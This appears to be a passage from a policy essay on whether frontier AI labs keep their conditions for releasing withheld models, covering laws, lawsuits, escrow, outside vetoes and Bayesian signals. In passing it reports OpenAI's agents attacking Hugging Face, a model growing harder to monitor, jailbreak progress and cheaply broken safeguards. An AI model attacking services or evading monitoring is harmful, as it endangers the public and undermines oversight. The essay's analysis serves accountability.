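| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, the lab must follow its published framework | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
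| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Yes, on terms close to California's | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | Indirectly, through the AI Act | Yes, but it must inform the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A lab's best-known policy may not be the document that the law makes enforceable. For OpenAI, the enforceable document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise covers its SB 53 obligations in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A state lawyer therefore can't assume that breaking a promise in either better-known policy breaks the law.

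Under its legal framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" until further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. The legal framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI still judges what risk is acceptable, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving that it had released a model too early.

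Some amendment rules also let a lab disclose a change after it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish important changes within 30 days of making them, as SB 53 requires. It could therefore weaken a requirement, release a model and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

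SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might apply to a lab that falsely announced it had met a release condition, even if the condition had appeared only in a blog post, but it wouldn't apply to a lab that openly abandoned the condition.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its November 2 securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Under the earlier inequality, a lab keeps its promise only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Offsetting a gain of $500 million would therefore take 500 maximum fines, all certain to be imposed. The law may still deter labs through bad publicity,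 or because a proven violation helps other people sue.

Europe can impose much larger fines. The AI Act's limit is 3% of revenue in the previous financial year, or about 11 days of that year's sales. Using the previous year favours a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $5.6 billion and the limit would be $168 million, less than one day of sales in the third quarter of 2026. The limit will rise once it is based on 2026 revenue.

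The European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. SB 53 gives California no comparable power. The US government showed in June that it could shut down Fable within hours, but it was acting on its own security concerns, not enforcing Anthropic's release condition.

Officials may also have reasons to be lenient. California collects taxes from the labs, and European companies want to use the labs' best models. A regulator who goes easy on a lab may face no consequences until something goes badly wrong.

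A lab could strengthen a release condition by copying it into its SB 53 framework. The lab could still amend the condition, but breaking it without an amendment would then be illegal as well as bad for the lab's reputation.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits ask California courts to restrain AI developers, and neither is about a broken release condition. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on state laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings about the danger.

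Four days later, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Both cases were about three weeks old in early December, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits of either.

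The nonprofits are asking for much more, which makes their case harder to win. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over. A court may also doubt that it should decide how fast an entire industry can develop. But a court order could stop a release, which few other outsiders can do.

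California's case is narrower and concerns an attack that has already happened. A win for the state could make labs expect to be held responsible for more of the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to withhold a dangerous model even if they hadn't promised to. But OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack, so a ruling might do little to clarify the standard for releasing one.

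Courts can force labs to disclose internal documents, which might show whether executives knew that a condition was unmet. But this usually happens long after the release, and plaintiffs can settle instead. If labs' frank warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to publish fewer warnings and vaguer conditions.

### Money in escrow

A lab could deposit money with a bank and instruct it to pay the money out if a named tester certifies that the lab released a model before meeting its condition. This avoids years of litigation over whether the lab should pay. The bank has no right to waive the payment, and the lab can't spend the money on something else first.

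A fixed deposit becomes too small if a model turns out to be more valuable than the lab expected. The lab could instead agree to forfeit a multiple, *k*, of what it gains from releasing early. If the chance of a proven breach is *p* and the gain is *G*, the promise holds when

*p* × *kG* ≥ *G*, or *k* ≥ 1/*p*

The lab would have to forfeit 1.25 times its gain if *p* were 0.8 and twice its gain if *p* were 0.5, however large the gain became. Revenue from the model is the obvious measure of that gain, but it omits some benefits of an early release, such as a higher share price or customers who later buy other products. The lab would also need to add to the deposit as revenue grew.

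Escrow is expensive even for a lab that keeps its word. If a lab pays 10% a year to raise $4 billion and the deposit earns 4%, escrow costs it $240 million a year. A large company can afford that more easily than a new competitor, so a rule requiring escrow could entrench the leaders. Billions of dollars would also depend on one tester's judgment, which gives the lab a strong reason to pressure the tester. Whoever would receive a forfeited deposit has a reason to push for the opposite result. Paying the money to a public fund that neither chooses nor employs the tester would reduce that problem.

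### Penalties in contracts

A lab could promise its customers or other organisations a large payment if it breaks a release condition. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes. If a customer would lose $10 million from the breach, a court probably wouldn't enforce a $5 billion payment.

The best partners are organisations that a bad release would seriously harm, such as hospital groups or cyber insurers. An insurer that covers a thousand hospitals could plausibly estimate losses in the hundreds of millions, and would want a high price for waiving its rights.

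Proving the loss would still be difficult. Most of the harm might fall on people who hadn't signed the contract, and a court could take years to award damages while the lab kept selling the model. The contract could let the partners ask a judge to block the release immediately, but the judge could refuse. A lab might also prefer partners that depend on its products and so are unlikely to sue.

### An outside veto

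The strongest way to hold a lab to its conditions would be to require an outsider's permission before release. Anthropic's policy comes close to recommending this for the whole industry, suggesting that safety would work best if third parties decided which developers must justify their systems and whether those justifications were adequate. Until a law creates such a body, a lab could sign a contract giving an institute or panel a veto over its releases.

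The most familiar objection to a review panel is capture: its members may hope to work for the lab later, depend on it for funding or come to share its point of view. Having several reviewers helps only if they are independent. If each of three independent reviewers has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least two are is 2.8%. If all three depend on the same lab for their income, that chance could be close to 10%, because whatever captures one will probably capture the others.

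Whoever holds the veto could also misuse it. A government might block a model to help a favoured company, or approve it in exchange for something unrelated to safety. Outsiders still don't know which of Anthropic's concessions ended the Fable dispute. A private reviewer might have its own commercial interests or leak what it learned.

Even an honest panel may be too cautious. People will blame it if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the medical research or software repairs that a delay prevents. If only one lab accepts a veto, its customers can also move to a rival that hasn't.

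Some of these problems are smaller if the panel can decide only whether the lab has met its written condition, must publish its reasons, and loses its power to block the release after a fixed time. Members could serve a single term and agree not to work for any AI lab for several years afterwards, but these restrictions would make it harder to find people with enough expertise.

Anthropic could try a limited version by letting its existing Long-Term Benefit Trust block any release that fails a written condition, and by requiring the trust's consent before loosening the condition. The trustees already receive briefings and can order outside reviews, and they have no financial stake in the launch. Shareholders might still change the trust's rules, so Anthropic would also need to make such changes harder while it was withholding a model.

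## How can outsiders tell a principled release from a capitulation?

No outside body had to approve the launch of Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders have to judge those releases from public facts. The launch announcements are little help, because a lab will say its safeguards are ready whether they have met its release condition or it has given in to pressure.

A rival's launch is just as ambiguous. It is a good reason to release a withheld model if it gives attackers an equivalent one, but not if it only takes customers from the developer. Executives can say attackers already have an equivalent model when their real worry is losing customers, and they may not know themselves which concern persuaded them.

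Outsiders can often check what a lab did, even though they can't observe its motives. They can check whether the lab set a condition before the release, whether the model met it and, if the lab changed the condition, whether the facts about harm had changed first. A lab with mixed motives can pass this check, and it should be able to, because profit doesn't make a safe release dangerous.

### Seven questions

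A release is more credible as principled if the lab published its condition before the pressure to release began. A condition published before a rival's launch can't have been written in response to that launch. But pressure often starts before the public can see it, since a lab may hear about a rival's plans and knows how its own model is performing. The best time to publish a condition is therefore the day the lab withholds the model. Even then, the condition is little evidence of a principled release if it is so vague that any release would satisfy it.

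Outsiders should then ask whether the evidence or the standard changed, which they can check by applying the old wording to the new results. If the model passes, the lab has kept its condition. If it passes only under the new wording, the lab has changed the standard and should publicly explain why in terms of harm.

Labs don't always explain why they change their release conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions of two companies' policies and finds changes without a clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google's September 2025 version covered new areas of risk, but it also let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors, and it no longer gave a doubling in the speed of AI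 research as an example of dangerously fast progress. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations for version 3.0 of its policy, which gives outsiders reasons they can dispute.

It also matters who checked the safeguards, and when. The best evidence is a result from someone with no stake in the launch, published early enough for others to object. A test that finishes after the launch may still be accurate, but it can't have influenced the decision to release.

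Outsiders can also check whether a lab followed its own procedures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways. A reviewer can grade the promises as written, turn them into specific controls and check those, or assess how mature the company's processes are. Grading vague promises leaves a lot to interpretation, while controls are easier to follow. However, a lab could pass every procedural check and still release a model with weak safeguards, so a compliance review can't replace testing the safeguards by attacking them.

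An outsider should be able to name a test result that would have stopped the release. If there isn't one, passing the test is no evidence that the release was principled, because a lab determined to launch would have passed too. The most convincing sign of a principled release is an earlier failure that the lab published and that delayed the model.

A principled lab will often have given something up, such as revenue during a delay or the goodwill of customers annoyed by strict safeguards. Ongoing costs are better evidence than money already spent on safeguards. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a change it said "carries real costs for us with customers". OpenAI runs extra monitoring on Astra whenever the model uses tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost".

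Outsiders can check whether the lab published results that made the release look worse. OpenAI's list of the seven most important facts about Astra's safety included that the model had become harder to monitor. But a lab can disclose a problem and launch anyway, so disclosure is better evidence of honesty than of restraint. It is stronger evidence of restraint when the lab also changes the product or the launch date because of the result.

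Finally, outsiders can watch how the lab responds to later evidence against its decision. Correcting a published figure, as OpenAI did for Astra's scores on a medical test, is a good habit but usually requires little sacrifice. Voluntarily restricting a product that customers already pay for is stronger evidence of principle. The lab's response comes only after the launch, so it can change an earlier verdict in either direction.

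### How far three signals move the odds

Each answer is useful only if it is more likely for one kind of release than for the other. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(signal | principled) / P(signal | capitulation)

The odds are the probability that the release was principled divided by the probability that it was a capitulation. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. An announcement that the safeguards are ready has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

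Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a release is principled and a 50% chance that it is a capitulation. The table gives invented likelihoods for three signals and shows what the outsider should believe after seeing each one alone.

| Signal | Chance if principled | Chance if capitulation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of principled release if present | If absent |
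|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab left its prior condition unchanged | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% | 32% |
| An outsider published a pass before launch | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| The launch came within two weeks of a rival's | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% | 62% |

If a lab leaves its release condition unchanged, the odds that the release is principled rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A principled lab has only a 60% chance of leaving its condition unchanged, because some will change it after learning something new about harm. A launch close to a rival's lowers the probability that the release is principled to 29%, but isn't conclusive, because a principled lab will sometimes finish its work in the same fortnight by coincidence.

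When all three signals are present, their ratios can be multiplied (4 × 5 × 0.4 = 8, or 89%) only if the signals are independent within each kind of release. This means that among principled releases, one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing another, and the same is true among capitulations.

The first two signals probably aren't independent. A lab that gives in to pressure can most easily leave its condition unchanged if it chose an easy test at the start, and outside testers will often report a pass on an easy test. Suppose 40% of capitulating labs with an unchanged condition also have an outside pass, compared with 10% of all capitulating labs, and the figure is 60% for principled labs with an unchanged condition. Once we know the condition is unchanged, an outside pass has a likelihood ratio of only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favor of a principled release.

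The first two signals together then multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5 = 6, instead of 20. If the rival's launch still has a ratio of 0.4, the final odds are 2.4 to 1, or 71%. The outsider who multiplied all the original ratios was too confident because they counted much of the evidence twice.

Dependence can also make the release look better. Outside testing takes time, so a lab that publishes a pass soon after a rival's launch probably started the tests before that launch, which makes the timing less suspicious. If the timing's ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the odds become 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, or 83%. The same three signals can therefore give 71%, 83% or 89%, depending only on how they relate to each other.

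People often make the same mistake when reading news coverage. Five articles about a successful safety test may all rely on one technical report by the lab. If so, the five together should change a reader's estimate of the odds about as much as the report alone would.

### Where should the odds start?

The example began at even odds for simplicity. Someone who thinks labs usually keep their promises should start with higher odds. Several studies have measured how often labs do keep them.

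In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used them to score the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

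The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%) and Google 23 (77%), while Apple satisfied only 4 (13%). A company that scored zero on an indicator hadn't necessarily broken its word, since it might have done the work without publishing evidence. Other scores were too generous, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they produced neither.

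Companies also scored lower on promises that were expensive to keep. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. But the average score for protecting model weights was about 17%, and 11 companies showed no evidence of any of the three security measures that Wang and colleagues looked for. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so these scores probably understate what they did. Still, withholding a valuable model is much more like running an expensive security programme than publishing test scores, so the leading labs' scores of 77% to 83% are too optimistic a starting point for estimating whether a lab will keep a promise to do so.

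The commitments companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul are closer to a release condition. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due in February 2025. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that month that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

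Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that by November, eight of the twenty companies that had signed still had not published one.

The published documents were also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, Cohere the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the policies could have been much better. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising things it never does.

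The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, partly through a survey, and seven experts graded each company in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic averaged 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

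The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

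Russell's statement goes further than the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which still require safeguards for dangerous models. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before Fable 5 and Astra launched and before both companies paused some work later in the year. Weakening a pledge openly is also different from breaking it. But no leading lab's promise to stop had survived unchanged, and a release condition most resembles that kind of promise.

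Someone relying on the White House scores might start at odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a principled release, and someone relying on the pause pledges at 1 to 2. The three signals in the example, with their combined ratio of 2.4, would raise the first person's probability to 83% and the second's to 55%. Starting at even odds is a reasonable compromise for the leading labs, with lower odds for a lab under heavy commercial pressure. None of the studies counted releases of withheld models, and there have been too few such releases to produce a reliable rate.

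A grade for a company is also a poor guide to any particular model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both received a C from the Future of Life Institute that month.

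### Four releases compared

The table applies the seven questions to GPT-2, Bard, Fable 5 and Astra.

| Question | GPT-2 (2019) | Bard (2023) | Fable 5 (2026) | Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lab write the condition before the pressure? | Partly; in August it named what might stop the release | No public condition | Yes, but the condition asked only for "progress" | Yes, in its 2025 framework |
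| Did the evidence or the standard change? | Evidence; the standard was never fixed | Standard; Google planned to accept more risk | Both; safeguards improved and the wording shifted | Evidence; the wording stayed the same |
| Who checked, and when? | Outside researchers, before the full release | Google; no outside pass is known | Outside testers before launch, mostly on a similar model | Outside testers before launch |
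| Could the model have failed? | OpenAI named no failing result | Google published no test | Hardly, under the April wording | OpenAI named no failing result |
| Did the lab give anything up? | Nine months, but no sales | Some users, through a waiting list | Hacking and most biology functions for the public | Advanced hacking functions for the public, and some delay |
| Did it disclose unfavourable results? | Yes | A newspaper revealed the change in risk | Yes | Yes |
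| Did it act on later evidence? | It could not recall the weights | Unclear | Yes, but under a government order | It clarified its tests' limits; no serious challenge is known |

Bard looks most like a capitulation. Google's best defence is that ChatGPT had already exposed the public to the same kinds of harm, so a second chatbot added little, and that the waiting list kept the first release small. But Google had said in its own presentation that it was willing to accept more risk. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know whether Bard would have passed the reviews Google used before ChatGPT, and only Google has the records to check.

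GPT-2 is hard to classify because OpenAI had no release condition to meet or break. The company had explained its thinking at each step and asked outsiders to study the model, and by November others had published similar models. OpenAI was giving GPT-2 away, so it lacked the usual commercial motive to capitulate. Critics can reply that it released the model after learning that GPT-2 could write extremist propaganda that a detector mostly missed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have waited longer if the similar models had never appeared.

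The case that Fable 5 was a principled release is stronger than the April condition alone suggests. No rival had an equal model, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a rival's launch that week. It also withheld the model's most dangerous abilities from the public and disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's later result supports the claim that the safeguards were strong, but Anthropic had added a classifier by then, so the result is weaker evidence about the version it launched in June.

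However, Anthropic had forecast the release before it finished the safeguards, and the institute was still testing them at launch. Anthropic wrote that its priority had been to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". That could describe a lab that accepted inconvenience to its customers so it could release sooner, or one that had already chosen a date and was looking for safeguards that would let it meet that date.

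Deciding between these would be easier if we knew when Anthropic chose the June 9 date, what test result would have changed it, and who tested which version for how long. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic counted "thousands of hours in total" by governments, private organisations and its own teams, but gave no breakdown. Since most of the hours in the bounty programme went into attacking Opus 4.8, the total alone doesn't show how thoroughly anyone tested Fable.

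OpenAI can point to the strict rating it gave Astra, which it could probably have avoided. It also delayed the release, limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to selected testers, and published results that critics could use against it. A company that only wanted to launch quickly could have made easier choices at several points.

The best argument that OpenAI capitulated is the timing of its verdict. On September 1 OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient, but in the same post it wrote that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming", or deliberate attacks on its own model. It launched the model two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models and described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. The new attacks may have been routine confirmation of earlier tests. But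 either they could have changed the verdict, in which case OpenAI announced it too early, or they weren't really a condition of release.

OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the original launch date, which would show how long the release was delayed, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Publishing some of the internal report behind that recommendation would help attackers, but publishing the group's conclusion and any reservations probably wouldn't.

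Like the signals in the Bayesian example, the seven answers in each column are not independent. For example, Fable's good marks for outside testing and for disclosure both rest partly on the institute's unfinished work. Adding up the favourable answers would therefore exaggerate the difference between the cases. The question about failure deserves the most weight, because the answers about who checked and what they found are much less informative if nobody could fail the test. In all four cases, the lab named no result in advance that would clearly have stopped the release.

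### When safety is the excuse for waiting

Conversely, a lab may withhold a model because it lacks computing capacity or wants publicity, but tell the public that the reason is safety. People then lose a useful product without gaining any protection, and they may ignore the next warning even if it is real.

This error also makes a later release harder to judge. Suppose a lab can process 10 trillion tokens a month. Its existing products use 9 trillion, and selected partners use the last trillion to run a new model. Offering that model to everyone would take another 4 trillion, which the lab doesn't have, so withholding it costs the lab nothing. In the third month, a new data centre adds 5 trillion. The lab announces that its safeguards are ready and opens the model to the public. It had no capacity to serve the public before then, though it appears to have given up three months of sales for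 safety. Outsiders should count a delay as a sacrifice only from the date when the lab could have served the public.

How a lab restricts a model is some evidence of its reasons for doing so. A lab can handle a shortage of capacity with prices or quotas, so vetting customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, fits a worry about misuse better, although vetting also saves capacity.

Outsiders can also look at what changed when the restriction ended. Between April and June, Anthropic greatly improved its safeguards and cut the price of a Mythos-class model by more than half. The lower price may mean the new model cost less to run. If so, Anthropic had both better safeguards and lower running costs as reasons to release it in June that it didn't have in April. The price is weak evidence, since companies also cut prices to win customers.

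Publicity is easier to rule out as a motive for withholding a model when outsiders confirm the danger. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both found that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so the warning about it had substance. GPT-2 is a less clear case because OpenAI's staff also wanted to make a symbolic point. Publicity is also unlikely to be the main motive when a restriction continues long after press coverage has ended, as with OpenAI's voice cloning.

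A lab could answer much of this suspicion on the day it withholds a model by publishing an outside test of the model's danger and stating whether it has enough computing capacity to offer the model to the public now. Labs treat the details of their capacity as commercial secrets, but a yes or no would be enough.
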